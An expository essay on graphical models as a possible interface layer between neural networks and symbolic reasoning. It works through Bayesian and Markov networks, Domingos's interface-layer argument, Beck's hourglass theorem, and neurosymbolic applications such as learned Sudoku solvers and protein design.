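# Graphical Models as an Interface Layer Between Learned Representations and Symbolic Reasoning

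## Graphical models, first-order logic and learned representations

A graphical model compactly describes the probability of each combination of values that a set of variables can take. It consists of a graph, which shows which variables are directly related, and a collection of numerical functions, each covering only a few variables. Maasch, Neiswanger and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025), describe the subject as a bridge between probability theory and graph theory. Engineers and scientists have used graphical models for tasks including medical diagnosis, speech recognition and error-correcting codes. Some researchers have also proposed using them as a common language between neural networks, which compute with long lists of numbers, and symbolic systems, which store statements about named things and apply rules to them.

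### Vectors and statements

In the simplest kind of neural network layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, passed through a fixed nonlinear function. The next layer does the same with those outputs, and training adjusts the weights. Given a photograph of a street, an intermediate layer might produce a vector of 1,000 numbers. This vector is the network's learned representation of the photograph, and it has no named parts. Position 217 isn't reserved for houses or alarms, and information about one house may be spread over hundreds of positions. Researchers sometimes find a direction in the vector space that tracks a recognisable concept, but they have to search for it after training. Russell (2015) points out in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that inputs such as pixels and strings already lack explicit references to objects.

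A symbolic statement consists entirely of named parts. For example, Parent(Bob, Charlie), from *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025), names one relation and two objects. The paper also gives the rule that x is an ancestor of z if x is an ancestor of y and y is a parent of z. From this rule, Parent(Bob, Charlie) and Ancestor(Alice, Bob), a program can derive Ancestor(Alice, Charlie). Because the rule names no specific people, it applies to any family and to chains of any length, including people added to the database later. However, something must first supply the relations and objects, and each fact must be either true or false, so the program can't represent a fact as probably true.

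Graphical models share features with both first-order logic and learned representations. Their variables have names, as in logic, and probabilities that express degrees of belief. A neural network could in principle supply those probabilities.

### Bayesian networks

A set of n true-or-false variables has 2ⁿ combinations of values. A table giving the probability of every combination (the joint distribution) needs 2ⁿ − 1 separate numbers, which is more than a billion for 30 variables.

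A Bayesian network gets by with far fewer. It is a graph of arrows with no cycles, in which an arrow from X to Y makes X a parent of Y. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, writes the joint distribution as a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of variable i's parents, and the vertical bar means "given". Each term on the right is a factor, a function of a few variables that contributes one number to the product. If none of the 30 variables has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough.

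Pearl's illustration has five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler runs, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The joint distribution is therefore P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet). With four seasons and every other variable true or false, this product requires 17 numbers instead of the 63 in a full table.

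The saving comes from the missing arrows. There is no arrow from season to slippery, because the season affects the footing only through rain, sprinkler and wetness. In probability theory, two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no information about the other. In a Bayesian network, each variable is conditionally independent of its non-descendants given its parents. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) notes that this property and the product formula imply each other.

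Many further independencies follow, and Pearl's d-separation test finds them by checking each path between two variables in the graph. Knowing the middle variable of a chain (rain → wet → slippery) or a fork (rain ← season → sprinkler) blocks the path. Where two arrows meet head to head (rain → wet ← sprinkler), the path is blocked until someone learns the middle variable or one of its descendants. Two variables are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is blocked. For example, rain gives no information about the sprinkler to someone who knows only the season. If that person then slips on the pavement, rain does become informative, because a slippery pavement on a dry day makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

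### The burglar alarm

The standard example of arrows meeting head to head comes from Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems* (1983). A neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and while driving home he hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake 200 miles away. He now thinks a burglary is less likely, because the earthquake "explains away" the alarm.

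Leaving out the phone call and the radio, the network has three variables, Burglary → Alarm ← Earthquake, and the formula

P(B, E, A) = P(B) × P(E) × P(A | B, E)

Suppose that P(B) = 0.01 and P(E) = 0.02, and that the alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 for a burglary alone, 0.29 for an earthquake alone and 0.001 for neither. Multiplying out gives eight probabilities:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Alarm rings | Alarm silent |
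|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.00019 | 0.00001 |
| yes | no | 0.00921 | 0.00059 |
| no | yes | 0.00574 | 0.01406 |
| no | no | 0.00097 | 0.96923 |

Each of the eight cells is a possible world, one complete assignment of values to all the variables. To answer Holmes's questions, we only need the rule that the probability of any statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

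The alarm rings in the four worlds of the third column, whose probabilities add up to 0.0161. Burglary is true in two of them, which total 0.0094, so P(B | A) = 0.0094 / 0.0161, or about 0.58. When Holmes hears about the earthquake, only two of the four worlds remain possible, one with a burglary (0.00019) and one without (0.00574). P(B | A, E) is therefore 0.00019 / 0.00593, or about 0.03. This is still three times his initial 0.01, because the alarm is more likely to ring with a burglar and an earthquake than with an earthquake alone. If Holmes hadn't known whether the alarm rang, hearing about the earthquake would have left his belief in a burglary at exactly 0.01.

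The priors here are illustrative. The four alarm probabilities are common in teaching, and a University of Miami table lists them with priors one-tenth as large. With those priors, the same calculation gives 0.37, falling to 0.003.

Suppose we write this example as a logical rule: if the alarm rings, there is a burglary. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, David Heckerman identifies two properties that make logical rules convenient. Given the rule and the alarm, Holmes can conclude that there is a burglary regardless of how he learned about the alarm and regardless of what else he knows. The second property, which logicians call monotonicity, makes the rule fail here. A conclusion follows logically if it is true in every world compatible with the premises. A new premise can only rule out some of those worlds, so the conclusion is still true in the rest. Holmes therefore cannot withdraw the conclusion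 that there is a burglary when he learns of an earthquake.

The rule could include the exception, so that it infers a burglary if the alarm rings and there is no earthquake. But Holmes could then conclude nothing from the alarm before turning on the radio, whereas the network gives a 0.58 probability of burglary. Once he has ruled out an earthquake, the rule makes a burglary certain, while the network gives it a probability of 0.90.

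Attaching a number to each rule is not enough either. Heckerman examines one system that does this, the certainty factors of the 1970s medical program MYCIN, in which a positive factor raises belief in a rule's conclusion. His rules lead from newscast to earthquake (0.9998), from earthquake to alarm (0.95) and from alarm to burglary (0.99). Chaining the rules multiplies their factors, so the newscast raises belief in a burglary, with a combined factor of 0.94, when it should lower it. Adding a rule that counts earthquakes against burglaries doesn't fix this, because the rule would also apply on a night when nobody reported an alarm. Unlike these rules, the Bayesian network has a single joint distribution to which every answer must conform.

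### Markov networks and the partition function

Arrows suit causes. They are awkward for tendencies with no direction, such as that of two flatmates to have colds at the same time. A Markov network uses plain links instead. In the definition that *An Algebraic Approach to Moralisation and Triangulation of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2025) gives, each clique C (a set of variables all linked to one another) has a factor φ_C, which returns a non-negative number for each combination of their values:

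P(x) = (1/Z) × ∏ φ_C(x_C)

The symbol ∏ means a product over all the cliques. The factors are scores and need not be probabilities. Say the flatmates' factor is 3 if both have a cold or neither does, and 1 if only one does. The four possible worlds then score 3, 1, 1 and 3, which add up to 8, and dividing by 8 turns the scores into probabilities: 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. The total, Z, is the partition function. In a Bayesian network Z is always 1, because each factor is already a probability distribution over its own variable. In a Markov network somebody has to compute it, and it has one term per possible world, around 10³⁰ of them for 100 yes-or-no variables. (Inference in graphical models is expensive in general, Bayesian networks included.)

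Because Z is computed over the whole network, a factor does not correspond to a fixed probability. The two flatmates are in the same state with probability 6/8, or 0.75. If we add a third flatmate and use the same factor for each pair, the probability that the original two match rises to 60/72, or about 0.83, although the factor between them is unchanged.

If every factor is positive, one can write the same distribution in log-linear form:

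P(x) = (1/Z) × exp(w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …)

Each f is a feature, which here means a condition that equals 1 in the worlds where it holds and 0 elsewhere, and each w is the weight of its feature. The flatmates example needs one feature, "both in the same state", with weight ln 3, about 1.10. A weight of w makes a world with the feature eʷ times as probable as a world that differs only in lacking it. A weight of zero has no effect, and a negative weight makes the world with the feature less probable. This form matters because the condition can be anything that is true or false in a world, including a logical formula.

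Independence is easier to read from a Markov network than from a Bayesian network. Two variables are independent given a set of others if every path between them passes through that set. Any Bayesian network can be converted to a Markov network by using its conditional probabilities as factors, but the new graph may not show every independence. Burglary, Earthquake and Alarm share a factor, so the new graph must link Burglary to Earthquake, even though the two remain independent until someone observes the alarm. Pearl explains that connection in an undirected graph is transitive, so if the alarm connects to both causes, the causes connect to each other. Plain links therefore cannot represent two causes that become dependent only once someone observes their effect.

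### First-order logic and the single exception

Both kinds of network are propositional: they cover a fixed list of variables, and a second house with an alarm needs variables of its own. First-order logic can cover every house in one line:

∀h (Alarm(h) ⇒ Burglary(h))

The quantifier ∀ means "for every", and the quantifier ∃ means "for at least one". The arrow means "if … then", and h is a logical variable, which is a placeholder for an object, unlike the random variables of a graphical model. The formula means that there is a burglary at every house where the alarm rings. A first-order formula is any expression built this way from relations applied to objects or placeholders, which can be combined using "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and quantifiers.

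Suppose the street has two houses, H1 and H2. Grounding the formula means replacing h with each name in turn, which gives Alarm(H1) ⇒ Burglary(H1) and the same for H2. The pieces without placeholders, such as Alarm(H1), are called ground atoms. There are four, and a possible world assigns true or false to each, so there are 16 worlds. The formula is false for a house only when its alarm rings without a burglary. It therefore permits three of the four combinations at each house, and nine of the 16 worlds. With ten houses, the same formula permits 59,049 of 1,048,576 worlds.

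First-order logic excludes every possible world in which a formula is false, and a formula with ∀ is true only if all of its groundings are true. Suppose the rule is that every house whose alarm sounds has had a burglary, and on a street of 1,000 houses a passing lorry sets off the alarm at number 417. That one false grounding makes the whole rule false. If a reasoning program keeps the rule as a premise, along with the alarm at 417 and the absence of a burglary there, no possible world satisfies all its premises. A conclusion follows if it holds in every remaining world, so when none remain, every conclusion follows. The program can prove both that H1 has had a burglary and that it hasn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) states that classical logic is not a viable option when information is inconsistent.

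Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, argues that a rule can't be repaired by listing its exceptions, because no one could finish the list. If a car doesn't start, the battery is probably dead, unless the starter has burned out, the tank is empty, or someone has pulled the spark plugs, and people plainly don't store all of this alongside the rule. Non-monotonic logics, which allow old conclusions to be withdrawn when new facts are added, handle some of these cases. Pearl doubts the purely categorical versions because they can't separate strong expectations from weak ones. Missing spark plugs make it almost certain that the car won't start, while old ones only make it more likely, so only missing plugs should stop someone from suspecting the battery. Plain first-order logic has no degrees, so a rule that holds at 999 houses out of 1,000 is false, just like one that holds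 at none.

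## What an interface layer is, and the argument that AI lacks one

The burglar alarm example needs both a rule that covers every house on the street and a number that measures how far to trust the rule. Around 2006, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, argued that most AI applications need both and that the field had no common language for writing them down. In *What's Missing in AI*, he estimated that AI, at the rate it was progressing, would take hundreds of years to reach human intelligence. He proposed speeding it up with an interface layer like those that other branches of computer science already had.

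An interface layer is a shared language of operations that the methods below it support and the applications above it use. People can build either side knowing only those operations. In the database query language SQL, for example, a shop's software can request every customer in Leeds with an unpaid invoice without specifying where the records sit on the disk or in what order to search them. Database engineers can make the search faster without knowing about the shop, and its software will speed up without any changes.

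Domingos lists seven fields with such a layer, including these four, and puts question marks in the row for AI:

| Field | Interface layer | Below the layer | Above the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer architecture | Microprocessors | Arithmetic units, buses | Compilers, operating systems |
| Programming | High-level languages | Compilers, code optimizers | Programs |
| Databases | Relational model (data as tables) | Query optimization | Business applications |
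| Networking | Internet | Protocols, routers | Web, email |
| AI | ??? | Inference, learning | Planning, language, vision, robotics |

### The argument, premise by premise

Domingos writes that in each of these fields, the new layer set off a period of rapid progress above and below it. He then claims that AI has no such layer, and that this has held the field back perhaps more than anything else.

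First-order logic was an early candidate for AI's interface layer. Prolog, a programming language built on a subset of it, came closest to becoming that layer but remained a niche language even within AI. Domingos blames the limitations that Prolog inherited from logic, and he thinks probability can overcome many of them, perhaps most. A typical limitation is that a single exception, such as a passing lorry, makes a rule false. *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* (Domingos and Lowd, 2019) adds that interesting formulas are rarely true without exception, and that those few formulas capture only a fraction of what a system needs to know. By 2025 Domingos was giving other reasons for the decline of Prolog and the older language LISP: they scaled poorly and did not support learning. Attaching probabilities to rules does not improve scaling and can easily make it worse.

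The fourth premise concerns graphical models. Domingos thinks they have served as an interface layer to some extent, since many kinds of probabilistic model are special cases of them. But they are propositional, so a programmer has to represent houses, people or documents by hand as a fixed list of variables, and the work is hard to reuse. They were also a common language mostly in theory, since researchers had many toolkits for them but no standard as widely used as SQL. The most popular toolkit, BUGS, suited Bayesian statisticians but offered a limited choice of learning and inference methods. Thirteen years later, Domingos and Lowd still found no standard language for applying Markov networks to domains of varying size.

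Domingos concludes that the layer must fully integrate logic and graphical models, not just provide them side by side. If a probabilistic program passes its results to a logical one that accepts only true or false, it loses the uncertainty in them. Suppose that a conclusion requires three independent facts, each with a probability of 0.8. All three hold with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, but the probabilistic program has to round each fact up to true, so the conclusion comes out as certain. Domingos integrates logic and graphical models in Markov logic, which attaches numerical weights to first-order formulas.

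This argument has a gap. If logic and graphical models each lack something essential, neither is enough alone, but it doesn't follow that combining them would be enough, or that the combination would be practical to run.

### Counting connections

Without an interface layer, researchers have to combine each innovation separately with every other. Joining n methods in pairs takes n(n − 1)/2 connections, while joining each of them to a layer takes only n and still lets every method work with all the others. For 100 methods, that means 4,950 connections without a layer and 100 with one. Domingos thinks the need for so many connections explains why researchers in planning, language and machine learning, who were all trying to combine logic with probability at the time, mostly did not benefit from one another's work.

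The count assumes that connecting a method to the layer takes no more work than connecting it directly to another method, and that every pair is worth joining. If connecting to the layer takes ten times as much work, the layer saves work only when there are more than 21 methods. If only one pair in ten is also worth joining, it saves work only when there are more than 201 methods. The argument is therefore strongest for a large field in which many pairs of methods are worth joining, which is how Domingos saw AI.

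Domingos accepts that a layer will serve some applications badly. His standard is the 80/20 rule, under which a layer should bring 80% of the benefits for 20% of the cost. A chip designed for one task is far more efficient at it than a general-purpose microprocessor, yet the vast majority of applications run on microprocessors, and many would not be worth building otherwise. He also concedes that a new layer is typically less efficient than existing alternatives, and he recommends one for AI "even if at some cost in performance". He judges that Prolog and BUGS both fall short of the 80/20 standard, but he gives no way to measure either percentage, so his verdict is hard to check.

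### The hourglass theorem

Micah Beck, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, worked out part of the trade-off mathematically. Beck (2016), in *On the Hourglass Model*, begins with a picture that network engineers often draw. Many applications sit at the top, many kinds of network hardware sit at the bottom, and the Internet Protocol forms a narrow waist between them. He treats the waist as a specification, which is a set of guarantees about how certain operations behave. Specification S₁ is weaker than S₂ if every guarantee in S₁ follows from those in S₂. Two things are then true:

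- Every application that someone can build on S₁, they can also build on S₂.
- Every system that can support S₂ can also support S₁.

A program that relies only on the guarantees of S₁ still has them under S₂, and any system that delivers S₂ also delivers S₁. Weakening a layer can therefore add supporting systems but not applications, and strengthening it does the reverse.

The original Internet Protocol, for example, let any machine send data to any other. Many home routers now share one public address among all the devices in the house, and an outside computer normally can't start a connection to any of them. More networks can meet this weaker guarantee, including those without enough public addresses for every device, but programs that connect one home computer directly to another now need workarounds.

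Beck advises designers to choose the applications the layer must support, then look for the weakest specification that suffices for them. The choice of applications matters most, and Domingos chose almost everything: planning, vision, robotics, speech, language and multi-agent systems. Each guarantee added for one of these, such as formulas that range over objects or quick answers, can only reduce the number of methods able to support the layer. Beck compares trying to avoid this trade-off to building a see-saw on which both ends go up together. For example, a layer might guarantee the exact probability of any query, in any model its users can write, within one second. No method could meet that guarantee, because exact inference in graphical models is intractable in general. The designer could drop the time limit, restrict the models or accept approximate answers. Each change would make some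 methods usable again but rule out some applications. An approximate probability, for instance, may be good enough for ranking web pages but useless for estimating a one-in-a-million risk.

The theorem gives only the direction of the trade-off. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that a change in strength sometimes leaves the applications or the supporting systems as they were, so an extra guarantee may not rule out any supporting systems. In a post for BLOG@CACM, *Minimal Sufficiency*, Beck adds that many specifications are not comparable. Formal specifications also often leave out performance, which is the main worry with graphical models. The theorem applies to performance only if the time limit is one of the guarantees, as in the one-second example.

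Weakness also doesn't explain why the Internet and Unix support so many applications that their designers never foresaw. By the theorem, weakness should have limited the applications they could support. Beck credits small sets of basic operations that don't overlap and that programmers can combine freely. In Unix, one operation starts a new process, which inherits the properties of the process that started it, and separate operations change those properties. Ordinary users could therefore write their own command interpreters, which earlier systems often reserved for the vendor or the administrator. Multics, an earlier operating system that several designers of Unix and the Internet had worked on, had many innovative features but was extremely complex, and it didn't spread in the same way.

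Graphical models share some of this economy. Domingos points out that inference in them is a combination of two operations, multiplying factors and summing out variables. Both appear in the calculation for Holmes's alarm.

### Whether layers cause progress

Domingos's table contains only layers that succeeded, but for the Internet, at least, it is clear how the layer helped. In the Linux Foundation's *Vint Cerf on Open Networking and Design of the Internet*, Vint Cerf, one of the Internet's designers, likens an Internet packet to a postcard. The sending computer put the postcard inside an envelope that its local network could route. At the edge of that network, a gateway moved the postcard into a new envelope for the next network. Networks that couldn't connect directly could therefore exchange data, and a new kind of network needed only an envelope of its own, which is how the layer achieved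 the saving from n² to n.

But having an interface layer does not guarantee progress. Mallik Tatipamula and Cerf recall in BLOG@CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?* that in the 1990s the Internet's protocols competed with OSI, a seven-layer design from the International Organization for Standardization. OSI also had interfaces between its layers, but it lost to the Internet's protocols. Beck discusses another candidate, the Grid, a system for sharing computers between institutions. Its promoters advertised a "thin waist" like the Internet's, but they required every user and machine to have a certificate from an approved authority. Beck leaves open how much this requirement hurt adoption, but it made the waist stronger and therefore harder to support.

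The causation may also run partly the other way. Saamer Akhshabi and Constantine Dovrolis built a model in which competition between protocols produces an hourglass shape over time. Boston University's *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011) reports that their paper was the most discussed at the networking conference, and that its detractors thought the model bore no resemblance to reality. If the model is even partly right, successful fields tend to acquire a narrow waist as they grow.

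Domingos makes his historical premise harder to test by adding that new layers usually meet scepticism and that only later research removes their difficulties. On that view, years of neglect are not evidence against a candidate layer. A fair test would include fields that advanced without a layer and fields that had one and stagnated, but he considers neither. His examples are good evidence that layers save duplicated work, but much weaker evidence that a missing layer holds a field back.

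### Automatic differentiation as a rival layer

AI has become a test case for Domingos's argument, because it has advanced far faster since 2006 than he projected, without the layer he proposed. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) cites engineers who report using AI for about 60% of their work, although they can fully delegate at most a fifth of their tasks. Either AI didn't need an interface layer to get this far, or something else served as one.

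The best candidate for a different interface layer is the automatic-differentiation library, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. To train a network, a program must calculate how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. Take a network with a single weight w, an input x and a target t, whose error is (wx − t)². If w = 3, x = 2 and t = 5, the library multiplies w by x to get 6, subtracts t to get 1 and squares that to get 1, recording each operation. It then works backwards through the record and multiplies the derivatives of the three steps, 2 × 1 × 2 = 4. The result is positive, which means raising w would increase the error, so training should lower it. The same procedure works for a network with billions of weights.

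A researcher therefore writes only the forward calculation, using a standard set of operations on arrays of numbers. The library derives the rest and runs it on graphics processors. These operations are an interface layer by Domingos's own definition, because chip makers have to support them and network designers have to know them, but neither group has to learn the other's field.

Domingos objected in 2025 that these libraries do not help with automated reasoning or acquiring knowledge, and that Python, the language they extend, was never intended for AI. In the burglar alarm example, Holmes can answer any question about the three variables from one joint distribution, whereas a network trained only to predict burglaries from alarms answers a single question. Someone would have to train it to answer the others, and nothing in the library would make the answers consistent. AI therefore has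 an interface layer for building and training networks, so the claim that it has none is out of date. It still lacks a comparable layer for stating uncertain knowledge and querying it.

Other writers in 2026 were still reporting a missing layer, though they put the gap in different places. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* compares current AI systems to computers before the instruction set, the agreed list of commands that lets the same program run on different processors. Without an equivalent, developers have to build each new system from scratch. For *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026), the industry's current substitute for a narrow waist is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside tools. The protocol covers the format of the messages but not what happens inside the tools. It can require a tool to return a number labelled "burglary",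 for example, but it can't ensure that the number measures how likely a burglary is. (Both papers also promote new architectures, which is a reason to treat their complaints with some caution.)

### Five tests for a layer

A layer between neural networks and symbolic reasoning has to satisfy people who work on either side of it. The history and the theorem suggest five tests:

1. Expressiveness: users can state what their applications need. For the burglar alarm, that means rules about any number of houses, with exceptions and degrees of belief.
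2. Affordability: the layer answers the queries that people actually ask, at realistic sizes, in a time they can accept. By the hourglass theorem, a more expressive layer can't be easier to support, and it may be much harder.
3. Joint training: an error in the final answer can correct the network's weights. This requires derivatives to pass back through the reasoning. Otherwise somebody has to train the network separately, with a correct label for every symbol.
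4. Stable meaning: after training, Burglary(H1) still stands for a burglary at H1. An application above the layer sees only the name. People usually decide what the entries in a database mean, whereas a network may adopt any use of a symbol that reduces its error.
5. Adoption: people above and below the layer use it. A layer with many inference methods and no applications saves nobody any work. Automatic-differentiation libraries already have users on both sides, and Domingos regards backward compatibility with Python as essential for any language that hopes to replace them.

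## Where graphical models have served as the layer

Domingos conceded that graphical models had served as an interface layer "to some extent", mostly at the conceptual level. They were very useful at that level because several models that engineers and statisticians had invented separately turned out to be graphical models with different structures, and the same method of calculation worked for all of them.

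### One calculation for many models

A hidden Markov model describes a sequence of observations x₁, x₂, … It assumes that each observation depends on a hidden state z at the same moment, and that each state depends only on the one before it. Drawn as a Bayesian network, it is a chain of arrows z₁ → z₂ → z₃ with one more arrow from each state to its observation:

P(x, z) = P(z₁) × P(x₁ | z₁) × P(z₂ | z₁) × P(x₂ | z₂) × …

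Suppose a neighbour wants to know whether the people at H1 are away, but can see only whether a light is on each evening. On the first night they are equally likely to be home or away, and on each later night their status is the same as the night before with probability 0.9. The light is on with probability 0.8 if they are home and 0.1 if they are away. The neighbour sees a light on the first night and none on the second.

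After the first night, "home" has a score of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and "away" has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. There are two ways to be home on the second night, so the neighbour adds their scores: 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.365. Multiplying by 0.2 for the dark window gives 0.073. The same steps for "away" give 0.0765, so the probability that the house is empty is 0.0765 / (0.073 + 0.0765), or about 0.51.

Each additional night doubles the number of possible histories but adds only six multiplications. For 30 nights there are more than a billion histories, and the calculation takes fewer than 200 multiplications. Speech researchers knew this calculation as the forward algorithm. It multiplies factors and sums out variables, as in the example of Holmes's alarm.

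Other familiar models are small variations on hidden Markov models and Markov networks. A mixture model, which can sort customers into unlabelled groups, is a hidden Markov model with a single time step. A Kalman filter, which can track aircraft, has a hidden Markov model's chain structure, but its states are positions and velocities with bell-curve errors, so the sums become integrals that have exact solutions. A conditional random field is a Markov network over labels whose factors also depend on an input, such as the words of a sentence. It gives the probability of the labels given the input without modelling the input itself.

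In the 1990s engineers had a very effective method for decoding turbo codes, a family of error-correcting codes, but little theory of why it worked. In 1998 Robert McEliece, David MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng showed that the decoder was an instance of belief propagation, Pearl's algorithm for passing messages along the links of a graphical model. An interface layer should make this kind of transfer between methods routine, but here three people had to notice the connection years after both methods existed.

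### BUGS, Stan and PyMC

BUGS (Bayesian inference Using Gibbs Sampling) came closer to a working layer. The user specifies which variables depend on which, and the program estimates the probabilities by repeatedly sampling one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* credits BUGS and Microsoft's Infer.NET with helping applications of probabilistic methods expand rapidly.

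Andrew Gelman's group at Columbia University and their collaborators first released Stan in 2012. It kept this division of labour but replaced the sampler. Its standard method uses the slope of the probability to move all the unknowns at once. Stan computes this slope by automatic differentiation, which PyTorch also uses. PyMC offers much the same in Python.

Stan and PyMC are both used well beyond the groups that develop them. Facebook's forecasting package Prophet fits its models with Stan. Researchers at Imperial College London used Stan in 2020 to estimate how much lockdowns had slowed COVID-19 in 11 European countries, and *The Economist* used it to forecast that year's US presidential election. Companies use PyMC-Marketing, a library built on PyMC, to estimate the effects of their advertising. In each case, analysts describe a model and fit it with inference code that someone else wrote,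 as an interface layer is meant to allow.

The people in these examples are mostly statisticians, though, as they were when Domingos judged that BUGS fell short for AI. One reason is that the most successful software for graphical models is weakest on true-or-false variables, which symbolic reasoning needs most. Stan doesn't accept unknowns of this kind because it relies on slopes, which exist only for quantities that vary continuously. To put Holmes's problem into Stan, someone has to write out the sum over burglary and earthquake by hand. PyMC accepts such unknowns but has to sample them with other, usually less efficient, methods.

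### Random fields on top of neural networks

In the mid-2010s, some of the best systems for labelling images applied a graphical model to the output of a neural network. DeepLab, which Liang-Chieh Chen and colleagues introduced in 2014, assigns every pixel to a class such as "cat", "bicycle" or "background". Its network recognised objects well but drew blurry outlines, because it worked on a shrunken version of the picture. The researchers therefore added a conditional random field that linked every pair of pixels, with factors favouring the same label for nearby pixels of similar colour.

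The random field raised DeepLab's score on a standard set of photographs, which measures how far the predicted regions overlap the true ones, from 59.8% to 63.7%. DeepLab's network was trained without the field. In 2015, Shuai Zheng and colleagues introduced CRF-RNN, which trains a network and a random field together. Approximate inference in such a field is a series of repeated updates that use only differentiable operations, so they made the updates into extra layers of the network. In their experiments, adding a separate random field raised the score from 61.3% to 63.7%, and training the field and the network together raised it to 69.6%.

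The BiLSTM-CRF, which Zhiheng Huang and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a simpler version for text. A network reads a sentence in both directions and scores the possible labels for each word. A conditional random field then adds a score for each pair of neighbouring labels. It can learn, for example, that the continuation of a person's name doesn't follow the beginning of a place name. Because the labels form a chain, the program can find the highest-scoring sequence exactly. Guillaume Lample and colleagues reported in 2016 that the random field accounted for 1.79 points of their model's score of 90.94 for finding names in English news.

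These fields soon fell out of use. A 2016 version of DeepLab gained only 1.3 points from its random field, and the 2017 version dropped it and scored higher than its predecessors. The language model BERT reached 92.8 on the same name-finding task in 2018 without one. The fields encoded broad tendencies, such as neighbouring pixels of one colour usually belonging together. Larger networks that used more of the picture or sentence learned these tendencies from the data, along with many that nobody had written down, so adding a field increased running time and improved accuracy very little.

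### Networks that write a problem for a solver

In *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning*, Defresne, Barbe and Schiex (2023) trained a network that outputs a complete graphical model. A separate exact solver, toulbar2, then searches for the most probable world.

In Sudoku, for example, each of the 81 cells is a variable with nine possible values. The network takes the coordinates of each pair of cells and returns a 9 × 9 table with a cost for each combination of digits. A cost is a weight with its sign reversed, and an infinite cost makes a combination impossible. For two cells in the same row, a correct table has positive costs wherever the digits are equal and zeros elsewhere. The network learns from puzzles and their solutions alone, without being given the rules.

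Training is the hard part. The partition function would have 9⁸¹ terms, about 2 × 10⁷⁷, so the researchers use an objective that is easier to compute, the pseudo-likelihood, under which the model predicts each cell from all the others. This fails completely on its own. Once the model has learned the rule for rows, it can always work out a missing digit from the other eight in its row. The error falls to zero, and the model gets no training signal for the column and square rules, which the solver will need on a puzzle with most of its cells empty. The researchers fix this by ignoring a random selection of the other cells at each prediction, so that the row alone is often not enough.

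Defresne, Gambardella and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving*, ignored ten cells at a time and compared the result with networks that produce the solution directly. All the test puzzles here have 17 clues, the fewest that can determine a unique solution:

| Method | Training puzzles | Test puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent relational network | 180,000 | 96.6% |
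| Recurrent transformer | 180,000 | 96.7% |
| Recurrent transformer | 9,000 | 76–78% |
| Learned graphical model and exact solver | 100 | 100% |

Training took a few minutes. Converting the learned costs into strict rules gave exactly the 810 that define Sudoku, one for each pair of cells that share a row, column or square. This match is better evidence than the perfect score, because an exact solver with the right rules will solve any valid puzzle, including ones unlike those in the test.

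The comparison is a little unfair to the other networks, which had to learn both the rules and how to search with them, while the graphical model used a solver developed over decades. Anyone who knows Sudoku could also have written the 810 rules in a few hours.

A version with handwritten digits is more informative, since nobody can write down rules for reading handwriting. One network reads the clues while another learns the rules, and the training data doesn't include labels for the clues. The first network reads 98.8% of digits correctly, but with around 25 clues per puzzle, many puzzles still contain a mistake. If the solver has to accept the best guess for each digit, only 69–73% of puzzles come out right. This rises to 92–93% when the network passes on a score for every possible digit, because the solver can then replace a likely 7 with a less likely 1 if the 7 makes the puzzle impossible.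 Rounding to the best guess too early, which Domingos had warned against, would thus lower the share of solved puzzles by about 20 points. A rival neurosymbolic system did equally well (92–94%) but took longer to train.

The method is slow to train on large problems when the clues have no labels, because the solver has to fill in the labels during training. Its tables cover only pairs of variables. The graphical model must also be the last layer, so no further network can learn from the solver's output.

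### Designing proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, drawn from 20 natural types, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. A designer often starts with the shape and looks for a sequence that will fold into it. The problem resembles Sudoku with 20 symbols and a different grid for each shape. In *A Generative Neuro‐Symbolic AI for Protein Sequence Design*, Defresne, Dessaux and colleagues (2026) present EffieDes, which uses a network trained to read a shape and return a 20 × 20 table for each pair of nearby positions.

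The team compared EffieDes with ProteinMPNN, a widely used network that chooses amino acids one after another and can't revise earlier choices. The task was to design two proteins, A and B, that join with each other but not with copies of themselves. Both have the same fold, whose natural form joins with its own copies, so each design has to make the A-B pair stable and the A-A and B-B pairs unstable. In the laboratory, 12 of the 14 EffieDes pairs tested joined, compared with 2 of 10 from ProteinMPNN.

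ProteinMPNN scored both sets of designs, and those from EffieDes did better than its own on the difference between wanted and unwanted combinations. ProteinMPNN could therefore identify good sequences that it had failed to generate, which suggests that its weakness was in search, the part a solver adds.

In a second experiment, the team redesigned a nanobody (a small antibody fragment) to bind a variant of the COVID-19 virus that the original no longer recognised. They tested one candidate from EffieDes and eight from ProteinMPNN, and only the EffieDes candidate bound. This shows that the method can work, but the researchers acknowledge that a single design is too few to give a success rate.

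Designers can also add requirements after training. The team asked for versions of one fold that used no more than seven, six or five types of amino acid. No known globular protein uses so few, so there were no examples to train on. The team gave the solver the limit as one more constraint. Structure-prediction programs rated many of the resulting designs likely to fold correctly, though nobody has made these proteins in a laboratory.

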